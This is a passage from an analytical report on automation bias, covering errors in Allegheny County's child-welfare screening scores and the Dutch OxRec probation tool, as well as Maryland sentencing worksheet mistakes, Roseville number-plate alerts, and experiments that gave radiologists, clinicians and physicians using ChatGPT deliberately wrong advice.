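De-Arteaga and colleagues used a logistic regression, the kind of model behind the housing office's scores, to predict what the worker decided. It adjusts for the family's assessed score, whether the case deserved a flag, whether the call came before or after the launch, the month, the type of allegation and the individual worker, since some workers screen in more cases than others. Four further terms measure how decisions differed when the shown score was too low or too high, and when a flag was wrongly missing or wrongly present. The main change from 2020 is that the analysis now holds the assessed score constant, so it compares a family shown 13 that should have had 18 with families correctly shown 18.

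The coefficient for scores that were too low was 0.530, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.70 (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 1.9). If workers had an even chance of screening in a correctly scored case, they would screen in a comparable case whose score was too low about 63% of the time. The coefficient for scores that were too high was 0.174, an odds ratio of 1.19, which would raise the same even chance to about 54%.

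The first of these results is odd because workers screened in the underestimated families more often than other families with the same assessed score. Relying on the score shown would have led them to screen in fewer of these families, and even workers who noticed the error and mentally replaced the 13 with an 18 would have treated them like any other family with an 18. The underestimated families must therefore have differed in some way that the assessed score did not capture.

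De-Arteaga and colleagues explain this by noting that the fault did not affect cases at random. They trained two models to predict the size of the error from a case's features, and both did much better than guessing. As with the housing office's broken shelter query, the families whose scores the fault lowered probably had long histories. The investigations' outcomes fit this explanation. Among screened-in cases, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case were 2.8 times as high for underestimated cases as for correctly scored ones with the same assessed score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, investigators do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

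Because of this, De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that a difference between the two groups cannot prove automation bias. They do think it can show that there was none, since workers who treat wrongly scored cases differently cannot be following the displayed score indiscriminately. This is right if automation bias means total obedience, but the score may also sway workers partly. Suppose workers would screen in 80 of every 100 families with long histories if they saw the correct score of 18, but only 65 if they saw 13. Suppose also that they screen in 55 of every 100 families with shorter histories and a correct 18. The regression would then find that workers screened in the underestimated cases more often, 65 against 55, even though the fault had prevented 15 investigations.

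Decisions made before the launch would normally help separate these possibilities. The data include the earlier calls, but neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so nobody can tell which of those families it would have affected.

The 2022 results for flags are similarly mixed. After the launch, workers screened in about 77% of the cases that deserved a flag, and the rate was roughly the same whether or not the flag appeared. That rate implies that they investigated about 1,500 of the 1,958 families whose flag was missing. But they had already screened in 65% of such families before the tool existed, so most of these decisions can be explained without assuming that workers noticed an error. The rise from 65% to 77% is more surprising, because the flag meant to cause it was usually missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of these families still had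 fairly high scores on the screen, and suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

For wrongly flagged cases, the 2022 reanalysis points the opposite way from the 2020 paper. Workers screened in these cases more often than cases that rightly had no flag, and the investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. Both results would be expected if the flags pushed workers into needless investigations. But only 41 cases were wrongly flagged, and neither result met the strict standard of significance that De-Arteaga and colleagues had set, so they call the results a hint of automation bias. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the 2020 paper compared wrongly flagged cases with all flagged ones and the reanalysis compared them with unflagged ones. Workers may have resisted wrong flags somewhat more than right ones and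 still have been swayed by them.

### Noticing an error or giving the score little weight

Workers could have protected families whose scores were too low either by noticing that a particular score looked wrong and discounting it, or by giving every score only modest weight alongside the call and the file. The second would not require them to spot errors, but it would offer less reassurance to an organisation whose staff rely more on the score.

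The best figures for judging between them come from Cheng and Chouldechova, who analysed 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. Like the 2020 paper, they compared cases with the same shown score. Workers screened in underestimated cases 27 percentage points more often than correctly scored ones. The difference fell to 12 points after adjusting for the month, the supervisor and the details of the case, such as the allegations and the children's ages. So circumstances that workers could have known about without suspecting the score account for more than half of the difference. The remaining 12 points may reflect errors that workers noticed, or things that the county's data do not record, such as a caller's tone of voice.

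In the same analysis, with the details of the case held constant, each extra point in the score shown went with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of screening in. If that is a fair measure of the score's influence, a score five points too low would have changed the decision in only five or six cases out of a hundred. Most of the errors were five points or less, so the fault could have done little damage even if no worker ever doubted a score.

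One of the 2020 findings fits less well with this explanation. Among the cases that deserved a flag, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. At 1.1 percentage points per point of score, that share should have fallen by 13 percentage points or more. Workers may have noticed the largest errors, which would have been the easiest to spot. But the largest errors may equally have affected the families with the most records to lose, whose calls and files gave the most cause for alarm. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the seriousness of a family's history could affect both the size of the error and the worker's decision.

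In similar analyses of referrals involving Black and white children, Cheng and Chouldechova found that each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a rise in the chance that workers screened a referral in, of 0.6 percentage points while the fault lasted and 1.9 points after it ended. This stronger association could have arisen even if workers had not sensed the fault and did not trust the scores more once it ended, because correct scores would agree better with workers' judgement even if they never looked at the screen. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that the county updated the model in November 2018 and January 2019, so workers were seeing scores from a different model by the time the fault was gone.

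De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped, since many of the workers had learned the job without the tool and were used to reading the raw records. They asked whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 long-serving workers with 16 who had started after the launch and 49 temporary staff. In unflagged cases, all three groups screened in underestimated families about 14 or 15 percentage points more often than correctly scored ones, with no significant difference between the groups. The newer workers followed the score slightly more closely in general. But if the ability to read a file came from experience before the tool, they should have been misled more often, and they were not. They still had the caller on the line and the same databases, so an office that took either away could not count on the same result. Because every worker at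 the hotline had access to the raw records, measuring the effect of that access would require an experiment that varies it.

Workers compensated much less for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, among cases with the same shown score, workers screened in overestimated cases only about 4 points less often than correctly scored ones. The researchers suggest that such errors may be harder to spot, or that workers would rather investigate a family needlessly than leave a child in danger. An organisation would need to know which explanation is right, because better information on the screen might help workers spot errors, but a preference for investigating is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and the organisation may share it.

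Workers did not know that the tool was faulty, whatever they did in single cases. Each of them saw one referral at a time, and a worker who doubted a score had little chance of confirming the doubt later. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention that, at least before the tool arrived, call workers did not learn what happened to a family after making their recommendation. The hotline is a real example of what could happen in the invented city, where a caseworker makes the right decision about the Marshes but the broken query keeps returning zeros.

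Chouldechova co-wrote all three of these analyses of the fault, and they all use the same county's records, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Her paper with Cheng is more cautious than the earlier ones. It describes patterns in decisions but makes no claim about their quality, because the data contain no reliable measure of which children were maltreated.

### Race and poverty

Letting workers depart from a score can also do harm if they do so more generously for some families than for others. In their 2022 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with the result of screening in the same number of cases by the shown score alone, highest first.

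| Share of cases screened in | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood with 20% or more of households in poverty | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 points both before the tool and with it, but would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. The gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods fell from 5 points to 1, and would have been 11 with the tool alone. But the regression did not show that the tool caused the fall. De-Arteaga and colleagues also did not find that workers followed the score more readily for one group than for another. They conclude that the gaps were smaller than they would have been with the tool alone because workers considered things other than the score.

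The last column is weak evidence. The county never meant the tool to decide alone, and the figures use the scores workers saw, which the fault had distorted differently for different families. Cheng and Chouldechova found that referrals about white children were more likely to be scored too high, so correct scores might have produced an even larger racial gap. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily better, since it may mean that the county missed children in danger or that it spared families a needless investigation.

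The fault could also have given an auditor who trusted the scores reason to suspect the workers of bias. Among cases with the same shown score, workers screened in those involving Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those involving only white children. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether each score was too high, too low or correct, the difference shrank to 0.2 points. The workers had apparently been responding to risks that the shown scores understated more often for Black families. Cheng and Chouldechova add that race can still affect decisions indirectly, through historical records that already reflect unequal treatment. The 2022 paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which adjusts for fewer details of the case, does find that workers screened in Black children more often at the same assessed score, both before and after the launch.

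A larger study by Rittenhouse and colleagues has since challenged the finding that the tool left the racial gap unchanged. It used 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to be screened in than those involving only white children. After the launch, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points in the highest-risk group. The two results can be reconciled, because the 2022 analysis had less than a third as many cases and estimated changes in the racial gap imprecisely. Its estimate for cases that deserved a flag also pointed towards a narrower gap.

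Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked whether the county had narrowed the gap by neglecting children in danger. They counted referrals that workers screened out but that ended with a child in foster care within six months. After the launch, the rate of such referrals fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children.

They attribute much of the narrower gap to the flag, which makes investigation the default for the families with the highest scores and so reduces the influence of a worker's own bias. The fault makes this explanation less certain, because their figures cover the period when it was active. In the first seventeen months, 69% of the flags that should have appeared did not, and the flag cannot have had its intended effect in those cases. If workers still began to treat Black and white families with similar histories more alike, the cause may have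 been the scores themselves, or the greater attention to family history that De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected.

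## Other working systems that gave wrong scores

At the Allegheny hotline, workers could often find what a score had missed by opening the family's file or listening to the caller. Dutch probation officers didn't have that chance, because they worked for years with a fault that nothing in a client's file could have revealed. But judges in Maryland could have corrected the miscalculated sentence recommendations they received by redoing a sum, and police officers in Roseville, California, who were alerted to a car because a camera had misread its number plate, could check the alert by looking at the plate.

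### A probation score with swapped formulas

The Netherlands has three probation organisations, which advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether treatment or a ban from a certain area would make a new offence less likely. From 2018 until February 2026, their officers used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in every advisory report. The Justice and Security Inspectorate counted more than 43,500 uses a year in 2023 and 2024 (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*).

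An officer first gathers information about nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, money and attitude, then enters thirteen characteristics into OxRec, including age, length of detention, income and drug use. The tool estimates the probability of any new offence ("general reoffending") and of a violent one, each within one year and within two. It also assigns each kind of risk a category. "Medium" means 30% to 50% for general reoffending and 10% to 30% for violent reoffending.

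Researchers at Oxford built the model from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. When they tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, it predicted far too much reoffending, so they scaled every prediction down by the same factor instead of retraining the model. In the Dutch test, a randomly chosen person who had reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who had not about 68% of the time. The Swedish figure was 75%, and chance would give 50%.

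The inspectorate read the probation service's program code, compared it with the published formulas, and found three faults that dated from the tool's introduction:

- OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for people who are not in prison, and the software used each for the wrong group. Prisoners got scores that were too low, and everyone else got scores that were too high.
- The software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, this gave them the prisoners' formula, so the two faults cancelled out.
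- In the formula for general reoffending, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571. In this kind of model, the difference makes the predicted rate of reoffending among drug users about 6% too low, before the final conversion into a probability.

If a programmer corrects the swapped formulas but not the second fault, short-term prisoners will start to get the wrong formula. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's letter to parliament about the inspectorate's findings, reports that the probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other changes. The letter does not mention a repair of the six-month rule.

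The Dutch tool also deliberately omits two factors that the original Swedish model used, migration background and severe mental illness. The probation service left out migration background to avoid discriminating, so the software gives everyone 30.75% of that factor's weight, matching the share of Swedish prisoners who had such a background. The developers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the tool treats everybody as if they had none and underestimates the risk of people with psychosis. An officer who knows of the illness could allow for this, but one of the thirteen questions is about psychological problems, and she might reasonably assume that her answer covers it.

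### A quarter, 21% or 6%

Officials have given different figures for how often OxRec was wrong. The inspectorate said in a press release, which Security Management reprinted, that the probation service had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its advice. When a member of parliament quoted that figure, the state secretary for justice replied that the risk category would have been different in about 21% of cases for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*, 2026).

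The lower figures come from a simulation in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*:

| Category produced by the faulty version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

None of these documents explains the figure of a quarter. It may be 21% rounded up. It could also be the share of cases with at least one wrong category, which would be 21% if every case with a wrong category for violence also had a wrong one for general reoffending, and 27% if no case had both.

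The inspectorate calculated these percentages by generating every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million of them, and scoring each with and without the defects. Every combination counted once, however rare it is among the people the probation service sees, so the percentages may differ from the share of real people given a wrong category. For example, suppose the defects change the category for 30% of the combinations that describe prisoners and 10% of the rest. If half the combinations describe prisoners, the overall figure is 20%. But if only one in ten real clients is in prison, 12% of real cases get a wrong category. Multiplying 21% by 43,500 therefore doesn't give the number of wrong categories a year.

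The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. In the simulation, the defects made 75% of the scores for general reoffending too low, and the inspectorate concluded that OxRec had mostly understated the risk. However, the swapped formulas made the scores of people outside prison too high. If the probation service mostly advises on these people, many of its real scores may have been too high.

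The simulation also counted the two omitted characteristics as defects, whereas the ministry's letter attributes the 21% to the software alone. If the intended design is the Dutch version, which leaves out migration background, some of the 21% results from a policy choice rather than a fault, and a programmer could not have corrected all of those scores.

All the scores were wrong by the strictest standard, because none of the probabilities exactly matched those of the original model. For general reoffending, probabilities that were too low were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, those that were too high were off by an average of 6.2, and a few were off by more than 15. Many of these errors did not change the risk category, as when the tool gave 35% instead of 37%.

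### What the probation officers could have noticed

Officers had entered the inputs themselves, so checking them usually didn't help find the fault. An officer could reread the whole file, find every answer correct, and still get a score from the wrong formula. The screen showed the probabilities and categories but not the weights, so she couldn't see which answers had raised or lowered the result. Officers also often don't learn whether the people they advised on offend again. Even when they do, one person's later behaviour can't show that a probability of 34% should have been 39%.

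The officers' training gave them little encouragement to trust their own doubts. Under the official instructions, OxRec supplemented their judgement and they could depart from it. But in a training podcast quoted by the inspectorate, staff heard that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin and that they should not simply push OxRec aside. They also heard that an officer who thought a risk was medium when the tool rated it low could check whether the percentage was one or two points from the next category, and adjust her judgement accordingly. But the tool's average errors were about five or six points, so a gap of one or two points was meaningless.

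The software prompted officers for their final judgement immediately after displaying the score. The inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, in which people shift their own estimate towards a number they have just seen. Officers could keep an estimate that differed from OxRec's but had to give reasons. The software automatically put OxRec's percentage and category into the court report.

The inspectorate interviewed five officers. Some said the score counted as much as their own assessment, saved them some thinking and explaining, and could settle a doubtful case. Others stressed that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool. Five people are too few to show which attitude was more common.

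In 2023 and 2024, the officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. They overrode the other 22%, but that figure doesn't show what share of the wrong categories they caught. Even if 21% of real categories were wrong, as in the simulation, the overrides could have included all of the wrong ones or none of them. The 78% also doesn't show that officers followed the tool, because they may often have reached the same category by themselves, especially as there are only three.

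Van den Berg and colleagues, whose earlier analysis the inspectorate cites, found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced the officer's final judgement most. OxRec was the most influential factor for violent reoffending, but they did not consider it decisive for the general judgement. Some errors therefore probably reached the advice, although officers who weighed the same facts as OxRec would also have tended to agree with it.

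The inspectorate did not count how many wrong scores officers adopted, or examine what prosecutors and judges did with the advice. A spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary told ANP, in *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, that judges consider all the facts and that probation advice is only one of them. This is a reasonable caution against assuming that every wrong score led to a wrong sentence, but it does not show how often that happened.

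### The pause, and a study that is still possible

The inspectorate began its investigation in January 2025 and told the heads of the probation organisations about its first findings in July. It blamed the long delay in finding the faults partly on inadequate software tests and on the lack of a single person or body responsible for the algorithms. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck had argued that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, and the probation service and the minister had defended the tool. That debate was about which characteristics the model should use, and it did not reveal that the software was applying the wrong formulas.

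The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The state secretary told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that the service had needed time to prepare new working arrangements and had not thought an earlier pause possible. Officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, but instead of using the tool, they have a second officer or colleagues review the assessment. The Ministry of Justice and Security wrote that the service intended to bring OxRec back after checking the whole implementation. The inspectorate had also asked for periodic retraining. It considers OxRec a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, a classification the probation service disputed. The state secretary expected to report on progress in autumn 2026.

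She also told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed officers' advice, because their judgement at the time cannot be reconstructed. That is true of any single report, but analysts could estimate the effect over thousands of reports. The probation service has data going back to 2018, which the inspectorate says the service could have used to retrain the tool, and the 78% figure shows that its records contain both OxRec's category and the officer's judgement.

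Analysts could use those data to calculate each person's correct score. They could then compare people with the same correct score but different categories on the screen, and see whether the officers' judgements also differed. The Dutch fault is better suited to this than the one in Allegheny County, where nobody could reproduce the failed queries. The swap is a known line of code that analysts can apply to any case, including those in which officers never saw its result. Officers also saw scores without the swap for a few months between the repair in autumn 2025 and the pause, which allows another comparison. Such a study would need to allow for other differences between prisoners and non-prisoners, but it could replace a catch rate of "0% to 100%" with an estimate.

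### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

One study of this kind looked at sentencing in Maryland, where guidelines recommend a range for each sentence and judges are free to depart from it. In the cases studied, a person filled in a worksheet on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, then used tables to turn these into a recommendation. This process involved no predictive model, but the person filling in the worksheet sometimes made mistakes.

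In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl used these mistakes to study how much the guidelines influence judges. A judge's sentence normally resembles the recommendation partly because both reflect the same crime, so the resemblance alone does not show that the judge followed the recommendation. But if two cases deserve the same recommendation and one worksheet contains a mistake, any difference between the sentences should come from the mistake.

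Suppose that sentences are generally eight months longer when the recommendation is ten months longer. If an error added ten months to the recommendation and the sentence rose by only four, the recommendation itself would account for half of that eight-month difference. The other four months would arise because judges would have been harsher in those cases anyway.

Scores that are too high and scores that are too low need to be analysed separately, because people may respond to them differently. In Allegheny County, workers compensated better for scores that were too low, perhaps because they worried most about leaving a child in danger. Judges who welcome support for a shorter sentence might instead compensate better for scores that are too high, so a score that was too low would be more likely to affect the sentence.

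The method comes close to a planned experiment because arithmetic errors are more nearly random than the failed queries in Allegheny County, though they may not be perfectly random. People probably make more mistakes on complicated worksheets, and someone who wants a certain sentence might make careless errors that favor it. As in Allegheny County, the comparison also cannot distinguish people who spotted an error from people who gave every recommendation only moderate weight. If mistaken recommendations keep even part of their usual influence, some defendants receive a different sentence because somebody miscalculated.

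### Number-plate alerts in Roseville

Police in Roseville knew that their number plate readers were often wrong. The city's Flock Safety cameras read passing plates and alert officers when one matches a car reported stolen or linked by police to a serious crime. In August 2026, Business Insider reported on police records about these alerts. According to Davis Vanguard, a Californian news site that summarised the reporting, Flock sent Roseville 1,427 alerts in 2023 and 2024, and police found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them, or about 1,010.

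Even when 71% of alerts are wrong, the cameras may misread only a small share of plates, because wanted cars are rare and a few misreadings can outnumber the real matches. Suppose cameras read a million plates, 50 of which belong to wanted cars, and correctly raise an alert for each of the 50. If the software also misreads one plate in 8,000 as a plate on the list, it raises 125 false alerts, and 71% of the 175 alerts are wrong.

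Flock replied that under optimal conditions its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly. A standard Californian plate has seven characters, so if each had a separate 96% chance of being right, the software would read about 75% of plates without a mistake. Mistakes probably cluster on dirty or badly lit plates, though, so the share of plates read correctly would be higher. Most misread plates also match nothing on the list and raise no alert.

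The company also blamed Roseville's unusual installation. The city photographed only the backs of cars, to avoid recording drivers' faces, and used older cameras that were higher up and further from the traffic than Flock recommends. Flock said performance had improved significantly since 2024. The police have not confirmed this, because their figures for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. In April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates it had flagged in the previous week were wrong, and described some as obvious misreads of characters that did not look much alike. One week is a small sample, but it does not support the claim of a large improvement by then.

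Roseville requires officers to verify every alert before they act on it. This was essential because 71% of alerts were wrong, but officers who dismissed them all would have missed the stolen cars that the system correctly flagged. The volume was manageable, about two alerts a day for the whole department, and the high error rate gave officers a reason to check carefully.

The department said it knew of no wrongful stop or arrest caused by the misreadings. If officers followed the rule, they caught nearly all of about a thousand errors. But the 71% covers only the alerts, not how officers responded to them. Officers might have stopped, questioned and released drivers who never complained or learned about the camera. To measure the catch rate, the department would have to compare the misread alerts with its records of stops.

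Checking each alert did not stop the same error from coming back. The software misread a 9 on one man's plate as an 8 and flagged his car at least six times. He agreed to remove a plate cover that officials suspected was the cause, but the false alerts continued. Unlike the Allegheny workers, the Roseville police recognised a pattern and reported problems to the supplier, Flock, dozens of times. They also met its representatives twice a month. Flock apologised and proposed moving cameras and updating the software. The city still uses the system, which its police credit with helping to solve crimes.

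The duty to verify also didn't help when the cameras missed a car, because officers had no alert to check. Police records describe such omission errors in searches for vehicles connected with mailbox burglaries, a break-in at a deli and reckless driving. The 1,427 alerts don't include the missed cars, so nobody can calculate the rate of these errors from them.

### How easily someone could check

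A misread number plate counts as a model error here because the software ran as designed and got the answer wrong. It is still easy to check, because an officer can look at the plate. A Maryland judge had to redo the calculation on a worksheet that showed no sign of being wrong, which took more effort. Whether people check may depend on habit as much as on difficulty. A rule required Roseville's officers to verify each alert, and they had seen many bad ones. A judge who seldom saw a miscalculated worksheet would have had less reason to redo the calculation.

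Of these errors, OxRec's was the hardest for a reviewer to notice in a single case. A probation officer with no particular reason to suspect the software would have had to find the published formula, enter the person's details and recalculate the probability. But the error was probably the easiest for the organisation to find, because the wrong formulas applied to whole groups of people. If a technician had recalculated a handful of invented cases in 2018, including both prisoners and non-prisoners, they would almost certainly have seen that the numbers did not match. Such a test could not have ruled out a slip on the next Maryland worksheet or a muddy plate in Roseville, so somebody has to check every case there.

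## Experiments that show people deliberately wrong advice

Experimenters who plant errors can choose which cases the errors affect and how large they are. Researchers had no such control when judges in Maryland and call workers in Allegheny County received wrong numbers by accident.

Psychologists were testing automated aids this way in the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) asked people to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computerised aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who relied on it missed events that people without it noticed. When the aid recommended a wrong action, some people took it even though the instruments contradicted it. It is useful to count these omission and commission errors separately because people without an aid can also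 miss events but have no wrong recommendation to follow, so only omissions can be compared directly between the two groups.

The comparison group also affects how one reads the later experiments. Suppose doctors diagnose 75 of 100 patients correctly on their own, 85 with correct advice and 75 with wrong advice. The wrong advice does no harm, since the doctors do equally well without advice. But an experimenter who left out the unaided doctors would see only the drop from 85 to 75 and might blame it on blind trust.

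### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, served to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

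| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Average over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by a small margin.

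The catch rates were at least as high as the percentages in the third column, because a radiologist can override an error without getting the case right. She may, for example, reject a wrong 4 but settle on a 3 when the answer is 2. The false override rates are easier to read off, because anyone who departs from a right suggestion must be wrong. They were between 18% and 20% at every level of experience. Experienced radiologists thus overruled right suggestions about as often as beginners did, but were more than twice as likely to get the right answer when the suggestion was wrong. They did not simply trust the software less, or they would have overruled more of the right suggestions as well.

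According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that they did not compare these results with readings made without AI, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms on their own. Still, the beginners' accuracy of 20% is about what a person would get by picking one of five categories at random. Trained radiologists can surely do better than that, so the wrong suggestions must have misled the beginners. The very experienced group's accuracy fell to 45.5%, but it is harder to say how much of that fall came from being misled and how much from losing helpful advice, especially if the 12 mammograms happened to be difficult.

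In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, once with an AI's markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms, such as one on a harmless widening where a smaller artery branches off. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

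This is better evidence of harm than the mammogram experiment provides, because the same people read the same scans. It is weaker evidence that experts are immune, because if the nine readers were split evenly, each group had only three people, and three other experts might have done worse. The kind of advice may also help explain why experts' results differed between the two experiments. A marking on a scan shows an expert exactly where to look, so she can recognise a harmless widening, whereas a suggested category for a whole mammogram doesn't show which part of the image led to the suggestion.

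Both experiments tested false alarms, at least in part. False reassurance may work differently, because it gives a reader less reason to look. In a mammography experiment that recorded eye movements, radiologists found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was none (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). They looked at these cases less often and for a shorter time. For missed cancers, this supports one of Skitka's two explanations, that people don't look for other evidence. With false alarms, readers presumably look at the marked spot and then doubt their own judgement.

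### Hospital patients and a biased model

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice when a model is wrong about a whole group of patients. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They worked in 13 American states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

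Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. According to *The Hospitalist*, the first two cases came without advice to give a baseline, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers had trained some of the models to be biased, including one that gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

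Without advice, clinicians were right in about 73% of their assessments. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they had advice from a reasonably accurate model and fell by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, when the model was biased. Both changes are measured against the clinicians' accuracy without advice, so the fall shows that the biased model left them worse off than having no model.

The harm from the biased model was almost four times the benefit from the good one. If these figures held in a hospital, predictions would do more harm than good once more than about one in five came from a biased model. That calculation treats every prediction from the good model as equally helpful, though that model was sometimes wrong.

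Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, but this didn't significantly reduce the harm. A clinician who worked with the same model for months might have a better chance of noticing the bias, because she would see many elderly patients with high pneumonia scores. Six cases are too few for almost anyone to discover a pattern, so the experiment is better evidence about early use of a biased model than about long-term use.

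*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right answer, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

### Errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

Doctors now also consult general-purpose language models, which answer in fluent prose instead of giving a score. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of what happens when those answers are wrong. The same team's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports the results.

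The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the diagnoses, the reasons for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

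Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received wrong recommendations in half their cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and it was 18.3 points for the most likely diagnosis.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case with an error. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors didn't affect the rest, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each of these cases. This estimate is rough because the physicians who chose to consult ChatGPT may have differed from the others.

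The preprint attributes the difference to automation bias, but the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors. Other trials give conflicting evidence on how much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (a simulation study of a voice-based assistant) cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. If ChatGPT helped as little in Pakistan, nearly all of the difference was harm from the errors. But the same paper mentions later work in which physicians trained in AI seemed to benefit more, and the physicians in Pakistan had such training. The errors lowered scores compared with good advice, and the physicians who received them would probably have done better without ChatGPT.

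The newest trial of this kind, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used a later model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 physicians with AI training. All of them received advice containing errors in three of six cases, and half also saw cues about how reliable the recommendations were. The cues raised scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some evidence that errors still mislead trained physicians, since those without cues had room to improve. The trial can't measure how much the errors lowered scores, because no group received error-free advice.

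The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the newer model would not have made them easier to catch. A better model should make fewer errors of its own, so doctors would encounter them less often. The 2026 trial did not measure how well doctors catch the errors that remain, which would require a separate test.

### Wrong forecasts about defendants

Two online experiments tested how people treat scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American state courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Unlike a tumour, which a radiologist may be able to recognise on an image, a future crime is not something anyone can check when reviewing the score.

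The participants were 225 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read short profiles of 40 people who had been arrested in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. The profiles gave the person's race, sex, age, charge and earlier convictions. One group saw only the profiles and was right 54.2% of the time. Another group also saw the real COMPAS scores and was right 51.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right 65.0% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its predictions.

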